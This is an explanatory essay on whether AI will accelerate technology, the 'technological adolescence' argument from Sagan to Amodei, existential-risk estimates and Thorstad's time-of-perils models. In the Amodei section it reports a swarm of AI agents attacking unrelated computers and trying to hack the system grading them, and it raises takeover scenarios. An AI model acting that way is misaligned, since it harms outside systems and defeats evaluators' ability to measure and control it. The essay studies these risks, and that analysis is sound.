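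An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI becomes extremely good at improving only one of them. Progress will be fast for a while, but even if that step eventually needs no computing power, the total will only fall by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked. AI could therefore make rapid progress in software and mathematics without doing much for the rest of the economy.

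METR tested AI systems on one such task, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours of work. AI agents had so far made only small contributions to the contest. METR gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 each to spend on improving it. The test is hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but research at the leading companies is hard for the same reason.

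### Looking for an acceleration in other technologies

If AI speeds up research in general, the effect should appear in the price and performance records of ordinary technologies. Cunningham suggests watching measures such as crop yields and the density of computer chips, which have improved regularly for decades. These measures would be better evidence of a technology explosion than AI tests, which are often designed to be within reach of current models.

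A change in the rate of progress would take years to detect in a single technology's price record. The price of solar modules, for example, normally falls by roughly 10% a year, with typical yearly shocks of about 15%. If that rate of decline doubled, about nine years would pass before the extra fall was twice as large as the typical effect of the shocks. Across fifty such technologies, the shocks would partly cancel, and if they were independent, a doubling in the average rate would stand out after one year. Real shocks are not independent, because a recession or a rise in energy prices affects many products at once, so detection would probably take somewhat longer. Farmer and Lafond's collection of 53 technologies would be a good place to start, but its data end in 2013.

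## The argument that humanity is in a dangerous adolescence

Faster technological progress would bring better medicines but could also bring better weapons. For about half a century, scientists and philosophers have argued that humanity is in a technological adolescence, though they disagree about where the danger lies and how long it will last.

### From Sagan to Amodei

Carl Sagan wrote of "technological adolescence" in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Sagan, 1978), an article about listening for radio signals from other civilisations. He thought its dangers included nuclear arsenals, national rivalries, growing populations and damage to the environment. He expected any civilisation we heard from to be far ahead of ours, since one only slightly behind us would have no radio telescopes. A signal would therefore be good news even before anyone decoded it, because it would show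 that someone had survived this period. Sagan called the period the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), and imagined that some civilisations survive it by limiting what people may do with science, while others die out.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit wrote that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that their descendants could then spread through the galaxy if necessary.

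The astronomer Martin Rees was more worried about individuals. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave our present civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. During the Cold War, only a few governments could have caused a global catastrophe, but Rees expected biotechnology to give similar power to small groups, or even to one careless laboratory.

In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks we have avoided black balls through luck rather than care. Nuclear weapons, for example, require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but nobody could have known this before physicists worked out how the weapons would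 function. If people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery, civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop every dangerous individual, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. This version of the argument doesn't require humanity to be immature on average, because among eight billion people, a few would probably use a technology that could devastate civilisation even if most were much wiser than they are today. Bostrom's remedy is far stronger policing and global governance, which could lead to permanent tyranny.

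In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord dated the start of the danger to the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, and estimated the probability that each major threat would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports that the 20,000-word essay, published in January, prompted much discussion on social media. Amodei begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence.

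Amodei's timescale is much shorter than Parfit's few centuries. He thought AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might be only one or two years away, and asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses suddenly appearing. The country might have hostile aims of its own, or obey a terrorist or dictator. Even a peaceful one could cause mass unemployment.

In January, Amodei thought stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading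 them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

He still didn't want companies to stop training models. He proposed that they admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

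In the September essay, Amodei also argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to display the faults that researchers needed to study. He believes that an extra year or two now, spent studying current models, could greatly reduce the risk.

### The three premises

The argument has three premises: technology gives people the power to destroy civilisation, that power is growing faster than the wisdom and institutions needed to control it, and this gap can close.

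Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for the first premise, but destroying cities is much easier than causing extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to find a defence in time. Existing weapons show that we can devastate civilisation, but the case that we can permanently end it rests largely on technologies that are still being developed.

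Engineered diseases are the main example besides AI. Amodei draws on a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned that new technologies would let individuals do what had once required a state. A mass killing requires someone with both the ability and the motive. The few people who could now engineer a plague are mostly disciplined scientists with good careers, who have little reason to do it. Amodei fears that AI will give their ability to people who have the motive.

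Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, the expected number of willing attackers is 0.001. If AI gives a billion people the same ability, the expected number is 100. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most such people are too disturbed or impatient to complete months of difficult work. But if one in a hundred of them persisted, we should still expect one attack.

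These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how many people would want to do this or how much AI would help them. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. He also cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied material containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. This suggests that some safeguards are weak, although making a weapon takes much more than the sequence.

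The second premise is harder to test, because wisdom has no standard measure. One alternative is to compare how long institutions take to respond with how quickly technology changes. Eighteen years passed between the first atomic test and the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Within four years, he says, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Even at METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 35-fold in the three years it might take to pass a law.

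Slow institutions can be effective if they act early enough. In 1987, governments agreed to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer, thirteen years after chemists published their warning. But those chemicals were easier to control because they came from a few manufacturers and anyone could measure them in the air. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. If dangerous work is becoming easier to hide, it will be harder to control even if politicians are as wise as before.

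As for the third premise, governments have sometimes reduced a danger that technology had created, as when they cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on how societies govern them, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. It is therefore reasonable to think that the gap can narrow, though a new invention could always widen it again.

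### Whether civilisations grow up

We know from billions of cases that most adolescents become adults, and an insurer can use mortality records to calculate the chance that a sixteen-year-old will reach thirty. Nobody can do this for technological civilisations because, as Sagan acknowledged, we know of only one, and we can't observe its future.

The analogy has other problems. A child's body follows a programme of development that natural selection has shaped, but species and societies have no such programme, and biologists have abandoned the old idea that evolution carries species towards a mature form. If humanity did develop like a person, we should also expect it to grow old and die. Adolescents also usually have adults around who have been through the same stage and can restrain them. Humanity has nobody to do this, which is partly why Sagan hoped that a message from extraterrestrials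 might contain advice.

The three premises don't depend on the analogy, so anyone who accepts them can drop the word "adolescence". The word implies that the danger is a normal stage that most civilisations survive, and there is no evidence for this.

### What the silence of the sky can add

If we could detect other civilisations, we could compare ourselves with them. Sagan and his colleagues estimated that our galaxy contained about a million civilisations capable of radio astronomy, though he called such estimates little better than guesses. They used what is now called the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chances that a star has suitable planets, that life begins, that it becomes intelligent and that it becomes detectable. The last factor is how many years a detectable civilisation lasts.

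Because of that factor, a failure to detect other civilisations could be a bad sign for ours. If one detectable civilisation appears in the galaxy each year and each lasts a million years, there will be about a million at any time, but only about a hundred if each destroys itself within a century. Sagan thought it was far too early to conclude anything, since astronomers had examined fewer than 1,000 stars. But if a thorough search found nothing, he thought the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters.

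Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this conclusion comes from treating guesses as known values. In their simplified example, the chance of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that implies about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is practically zero.

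But several of the factors might be much smaller than 0.1, and multiplying a few small factors gives a tiny result. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its whole range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations was still about 100, because a minority of the draws produced very crowded galaxies. An empty sky therefore shouldn't surprise anyone who is this uncertain about the factors.

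They then did the same with scientists' published estimates, repeatedly picking one for each factor. In 30% of the combinations, the expected number of civilisations in our galaxy was below one, and in 10% it was low enough for us to be alone in the observable universe. These estimates probably understate the uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues think our uncertainty about how often life begins spans at least 200 powers of ten, compared with about eight for how long civilisations last.

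The silence is therefore mostly evidence that life or intelligence rarely gets started, and it should hardly change our view of how long civilisations survive. Self-destruction is also a poor explanation for the silence unless almost every civilisation destroys itself. If a million civilisations had arisen and 99% had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence gives us no good reason to be pessimistic about human survival.

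If no other civilisation ever existed, we have no examples of one surviving or failing to survive a dangerous adolescence, so the silence gives us no reason for optimism either. We may also not be alone. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Fermi Paradox* (2016) calculates that human signals have reached only a negligible fraction of the galaxy, and other civilisations' signals may not have had time to reach us.

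Even a message from another civilisation would be less reassuring than Sagan hoped, because it would show that survival is possible but not whether it is likely. Civilisations that survive have far longer to transmit than those that don't, so any message we received would probably come from a survivor, even if only one civilisation in a thousand survived.

### Natural risk and the risk since 1945

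There is better evidence that existential risk has risen, because we can estimate how large it was before modern technology. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is μ each year, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt).

If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so a risk that high is almost impossible. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given it a 10% chance, so the true risk is probably lower than that. This method covers all natural causes, including undiscovered ones, without separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and diseases.

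The table adds a calculation for the period since the first atomic bomb, using the same formula.

| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the maximum risk | Maximum yearly risk | Same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |
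| Since the first atomic bomb, 81 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 35 | 94% |

Natural risk is therefore very low, but 81 years of survival can't rule out even an enormous risk from technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their limits on natural risk don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced.

One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. A species that died out after 5,000 years would leave nobody to study its fossils, so our long survival may just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. If that time is partly random and the yearly risk of extinction is high, the species that survive long enough to do science will mostly be those that developed it unusually early. They would have short histories, whereas ours is long. In the simplest model, correcting for survivorship raises the limits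 on the risk by less than a factor of two. The objection succeeds only if science must take close to 200,000 years to appear, with almost no variation, which they find implausible.

There are also records of accidents and false alarms since 1945. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, the captain wanted to use the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979, someone at the American air defence headquarters ran a training exercise on the live warning system, which then displayed a massive Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

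These incidents are hard to convert into a probability. If ten of them each had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, we had a 90% chance of escaping all ten. If each had a 5% chance, we still had a 60% chance. The lack of a nuclear war therefore can't show how close we came. One person may see Petrov's decision as luck, and another may see it as evidence that the system worked because it left the decision to a human. Even a full nuclear war might leave enough survivors to rebuild, so the incidents are better evidence of a risk of catastrophe than of extinction.

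### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the following chances of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The table leaves out some of the smaller risks.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
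| AI whose goals conflict with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human causes | 1 in 30 |
| Other human causes | 1 in 50 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

These estimates are Ord's judgements rather than the results of a model, and he said each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. They also allow for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks, and would have been substantially higher if he had assumed people would carry on as usual.

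Nearly all of Ord's total comes from causes nobody has experienced. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.3%. Without AI, the total falls from 1 in 6 (about 17%) to roughly 9%. His estimate therefore depends partly on a forecast of what AI and biotechnology will be able to do by 2120. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly could accept all his reasoning about nuclear weapons and still reach a much lower total.

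The 0.1% limit on natural risk is more reliable than Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of total risk, because it depends mainly on the age of fossils. His estimate is more than a hundred times that limit, so the total risk could be far lower than he thinks and still be much higher than it was before 1945.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose early AI forecasts turned out to be too cautious, was mainly meant to estimate existential risks and test whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked on the questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then combined the teams. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments and updated their forecasts. The organisers paid people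 for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

The table gives the median forecasts for events before 2100. The organisers defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
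|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The institute tried again with a smaller project, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent about eight weeks studying the question together. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics thought there was about a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI in that time, and the worried group thought there was about a 40% chance. So they disagreed partly about how soon AI would become powerful, and evidence on the pace of progress might help to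 settle that.

Both sides' estimates may be unreliable. People who choose to study a danger probably worry about it more than most, so the experts' estimates may be too high. Superforecasters earned their reputations on short-range questions, and they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. But when the institute graded the early questions, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how much existential risk they expected.

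People also find it hard to express very small probabilities. In a separate survey, the institute found that members of the public typically put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, but at 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, with other rare events as examples. Superforecasters who say 1% might also mean little more than "very unlikely".

Taken literally, however, even the superforecasters' 1% supports the view that risk has risen. If natural extinction risk is at most 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction between 2022 and 2100 is at most about 0.09%. The superforecasters, the more sceptical of the two groups, put the total risk at least ten times higher, and the experts put it at least sixty times higher.

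Nobody will be able to score these forecasts properly. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score them. If it survives, the outcome will barely distinguish a 1% estimate of the risk from Ord's, because the first gave survival a 99% chance and Ord gave it 83%. Someone who now thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should, if humanity survives the century, raise the probability of the lower one to only 54%. Checking whether forecasts of 1% come true about once in a hundred times would require many similar civilisations. The organisers gave participants an incentive by paying them partly for predicting what other forecasters would say. This rewards careful thought about how others will reason, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

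### Pinker and the decline of danger

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks much of this worry is misplaced. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he describes long declines in deaths from war, murder, famine, accidents and natural disasters. He argues that people have used technology to make themselves safer as well as more powerful, and that very few people have both the wish to kill millions and the skill and patience to do it. He also points to the poor record of people who predicted doom, and worries that constant talk of catastrophe makes people fatalistic.

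A decline in ordinary deaths is weak evidence about rare, enormous disasters, just as an insurer's steady yearly payouts are weak evidence about a claim on one huge policy. In a 2018 study of wars since 1823, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could confidently distinguish it from chance. The long decline in murders is better established, but it doesn't make nuclear war less likely.

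The failure of all past predictions of human extinction means little, because nobody would have been around to see a correct one come true. But Pinker's argument from failed predictions works well against people who predicted smaller disasters, which survivors would have noticed. In the late 1960s, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

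Rees bet Pinker that one such smaller disaster would happen by the end of 2020, with bioterrorism or a biological accident causing at least a million casualties in a single event. Covid-19 caused far more than that, but nobody has established whether it began with a laboratory accident, so they haven't agreed on who won.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

Other critics look at who benefits from the warnings. Quartz said Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement" for his company as well as a warning. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that by September, Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents it would need to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy to a proposal that doesn't go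 nearly far enough. It also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance.

The New Indian Express connects the complaint to the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A large AI company can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor can't, so a rule that is expensive for everyone may still help the leading companies. Existential risk researchers have a similar but smaller interest, because their funding depends on donors who think the danger is serious.

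Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. He replies that the company has tried to put prudence before profit, but outsiders can't easily verify this. A better reply is that the argument is much older than the AI industry. Sagan, Parfit and Rees made it without an AI company's interests to protect, and the evidence about natural extinction and nuclear accidents doesn't depend on trusting anyone's claims about AI.

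The complaint has more force against claims that outsiders can't check. Amodei's timescale depends partly on what he has seen inside Anthropic, including how much AI is speeding up its research, and he has a financial interest in investors believing that his products are extremely powerful. It therefore makes sense to give his estimates of timing less weight, at least until independent evaluators confirm them. But outsiders have examined some of the evidence of faults in AI systems, as when METR investigated the OpenAI incident and published its own account. People who dismiss the danger can have interests too. Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" while arguing that whoever wins the race to build it will win everything.

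## Whether the danger would pass, and why that matters

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction this century is often not a reason to make reducing that risk a top priority. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, preventing a catastrophe now will probably gain humanity only a few more centuries. Survival is worth far more if the danger will soon pass.

### What survival is worth if the risk never falls

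Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, the risk of extinction in each century is r, and nothing has any value after extinction. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the future is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

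The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20%, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f but doesn't affect later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which add up to v/r. So the project is worth

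fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. The starting level doesn't matter because the same proportional cut is ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe in the more dangerous world, but the future it saves there is worth a tenth as much.

Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v. That is still enormous, since it includes the lives of billions of people, but it is tiny compared with the 10 million billion lives in Bostrom's calculation. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, fighting poverty, but he accepts that it may still be quite valuable.

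Under other assumptions, a project to reduce risk is often worth less when the risk is high. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v if it is 20%. Even a project that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth just 0.56v. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000v at a risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5v at a risk of 20%.

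The result is less secure if value grows very quickly. Suppose that from next century, each century were a billion times as valuable as this one, perhaps because people had settled much of the galaxy. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 80 million v, even if the risk stayed at 20% forever. Thorstad doubts that value will grow nearly this fast. Demographers expect the population to shrink eventually, and settling other star systems would take many millennia.

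### A dangerous period that ends

The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. To add this to the model, let the dangerous period last N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each. Afterwards the risk is s per century, so the safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

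fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and is always less than fv. The second is the gain from reaching safety. To get it, humanity has to survive this century because of the project and then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries.

If r = 20%, f = 10% and the later risk is 1 in 10,000, the safe future is worth 9,999v. If the dangerous period lasts five centuries, the second term is 0.02 × 0.8⁴ × 9,999v, or about 82v, and the first adds only 0.07v. If it lasts fifty centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of surviving the other 49, and the second term falls to 0.004v. The total is then about 0.1v, the same as if the danger never ended.

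The table shows the value of the same project for other lengths and later risks.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

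The length of the dangerous period matters because each extra century of it reduces the chance of reaching safety by a fifth. The risk that remains afterwards determines how long humanity can then expect to last, which is about 10,000 years if the risk is 1% a century and about a million years if it is 0.01%.

In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and the other after a year. The first should do everything possible to survive the weekend. The second is almost certain to die before the year ends, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

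Higher risk can still make prevention more valuable if the danger passes quickly. If the danger lasts five centuries, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 82v when the risk is 20% but only 18v when it is 2%. If it lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.1v at 20% and 7.5v at 2%. So the case for prevention depends more on the danger ending soon if this century is extremely dangerous than if it is only moderately dangerous.

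Even a small chance that the danger will pass can greatly raise the project's value. If we give a 10% chance to the five-century case and a 90% chance to permanent danger, the project is worth about 8v, which is much less than 82v but about eighty times its value if the danger is sure to continue. An even lower later risk would raise the figure further, so much of the disagreement is about how likely extreme safety is.

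Humanity would need to be very safe to last as long as the Earth stays habitable. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that a billion years is ten million centuries. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of no more than about 2 in a million per century. A 50% chance requires an average risk of no more than about 1 in 14 million per century.

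### Better defences against each danger

People who blame technology for the present danger have to explain why more technology would make the future safe. In a 2022 comment reproduced in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to protect them from engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the cold and crop failures that followed. If local factories could make almost everything, survivors could also rebuild without global supply chains.

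Thorstad's main objection to defences of this kind is that they can create new dangers, so spending more on safety doesn't always make humanity safer. Protecting humanity from large asteroids would require technology that can change their course. But people could use the same technology to direct an asteroid towards the Earth, and Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea.

This objection applies better to asteroid deflection than to most of Shulman's list. It is hard to see how anyone could destroy civilisation with an air filter or a virus test. A bigger problem is that the list mostly covers known dangers. Its defences against disease and nuclear winter would not protect against a danger that nobody has thought of.

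New dangers might eventually stop appearing if there are only so many important technologies to discover. A civilisation that had found them all, and survived, would know what it had to defend against. That would be a good reason to expect the danger to end, but we wouldn't know when. If discovery takes another fifty centuries at a 20% risk in each, the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 70,000, so the safe future hardly affects the value of what we do now.

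### Wiser institutions

Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect people to become less prejudiced and better at thinking about distant risks over this century. Ord imagines humanity as a whole acquiring virtues such as patience and unity, even if the average person doesn't change. Thorstad replies that neither Bostrom nor Ord has shown how this would reduce risk enough. Going from 20% a century to 0.01% would be a 2,000-fold reduction.

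Thorstad considers unity first. A country with 5% of the world's population bears roughly 5% of the harm from human extinction, so it has too little reason to pay for everyone's safety. A united world would bear all of the harm, which would give it at most about twenty times as much reason to act, an increase he considers far too small.

But a twentyfold increase in the reason to act could reduce risk by much more than twentyfold. Rival countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear each other. A united world would care about more people, and it would also have no rival to fear. Like the global governance that Bostrom proposed, though, it could become a permanent tyranny.

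Some governments have appointed commissioners to represent future generations, but Thorstad thinks voters would reject a government much more patient than they are. At first, voters may not need much patience to support reducing the risk. At a constant 20% risk per century, someone with fifty years left to live has about an 11% chance of dying in an extinction event, and so has a strong selfish reason to demand action. At 1% per century, that chance is only 0.5%. Self-interest might therefore bring the risk down a long way, but weaken well before the risk reached 1 in 10,000.

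### Settling other planets

If people lived on many planets, a single asteroid or volcano couldn't kill everyone. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space for this reason, and Elon Musk has given it as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. Thorstad accepts that settlement would protect humanity from most natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from these at only about 1 in 10,000 this century. A settlement on Mars would help much less against a hostile AI that had already taken over the Earth, or against people determined to spread an engineered disease. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but they would come too late to make the dangerous period short.

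Matthew Rendall thinks this is too pessimistic. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), he argues that distance would make wars between settlements difficult and mostly pointless, just as the Amazon may have helped to prevent wars in South America. An AI or a computer virus can travel as a signal, but somebody has to receive it. Some settlers would probably leave Earth to escape its civilisation and would refuse all contact. Only a few such settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

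How much settlement would reduce the risk depends mainly on how many dangers could reach every settlement. Suppose ten settlements each have a 20% chance of dying out in a given century. If the dangers are independent, the chance that all ten die out in the same century is about 1 in 10 million. But if there is also a 1% chance of a catastrophe that reaches all of them, the total risk can't fall below 1%. Even if settlement lowered the risk to 1% per century within five centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only 0.9v.

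Commenters on Rendall's post thought a hostile AI could reach every space settlement. Sending a weapon across the solar system is much easier than sending a human colony, and a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Settlements would also be fragile, because people outside the Earth need advanced technology just to breathe. Rendall replied that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down a few distant hermits. This is reasonable for human attackers, but less so for an AI that would use all available matter to build computers.

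Settlement could also create new dangers. According to The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* that settling space is an existential threat in the same category as nuclear war. In a passage Rendall quotes, Deudney compares a settled solar system to the Polynesian islands "with hydrogen bombs". Christopher Lankhof disagrees, arguing in *Security Among The Stars* that well-managed settlement could significantly increase security at a manageable cost. Both could be right, since settlements close enough to fight each other might add to the danger for centuries before more distant ones reduced it.

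### AI that enforces stability

The most radical items on Shulman's list involve AI. AI systems that share human values could block hostile ones and enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also expects the world to keep changing until it settles into a stable arrangement. If that happened soon, the dangerous period could end within a century or two, and the risk afterwards could be extremely low.

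Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because he thinks it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. But many of the people he criticises think AI is both the greatest danger and the most likely way out of it, so he omits one of their most important reasons for expecting safety.

Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that superintelligent AI is either impossible or a danger humanity must survive only once, when it arrives, rather than again every century. If humanity survives, a benevolent AI with no rivals might deal with the other existential risks too. On this view, even a very high risk this century is compatible with a long and safe future.

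The arrival of AI may not be a single test, however. Companies train new AI systems every few months, and each could have dangerous faults that the previous one lacked. There is a single test only if the first successful system can control or prevent all the later ones. This requires an extraordinary concentration of power, which could enforce a dictator's wishes just as reliably. Lock-in could therefore end the danger of extinction and still be an existential catastrophe, if it made a dictatorship permanent.

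### Getting richer and buying safety

In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that risk rises and then falls as societies grow richer, because they first get rich enough to build dangerous technologies and only later get rich enough to spend heavily on protection from them. Economists call a similar pattern in pollution the environmental Kuznets curve. *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, explains that we already make much larger sacrifices to prevent deaths than people did a hundred years ago, because we are richer and value life more.

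Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has doubts about it. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk grows with how much people consume, whereas most people worried about extinction blame technologies such as AI. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety, but real societies spend very little on preventing extinction. Aschenbrenner warned in his paper's abstract that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and safety research quickly becomes less productive.

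*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) replaces the model with one in which technology itself creates the danger. It first leaves out spending on safety. Suppose existing technology creates a 0.2% risk of extinction each year until new inventions remove it a century later. Humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving the century. If progress is twice as fast, the danger lasts fifty years and the chance of surviving it rises to 90%. Stopping progress would make the danger permanent, and even a small permanent risk eventually leads to extinction.

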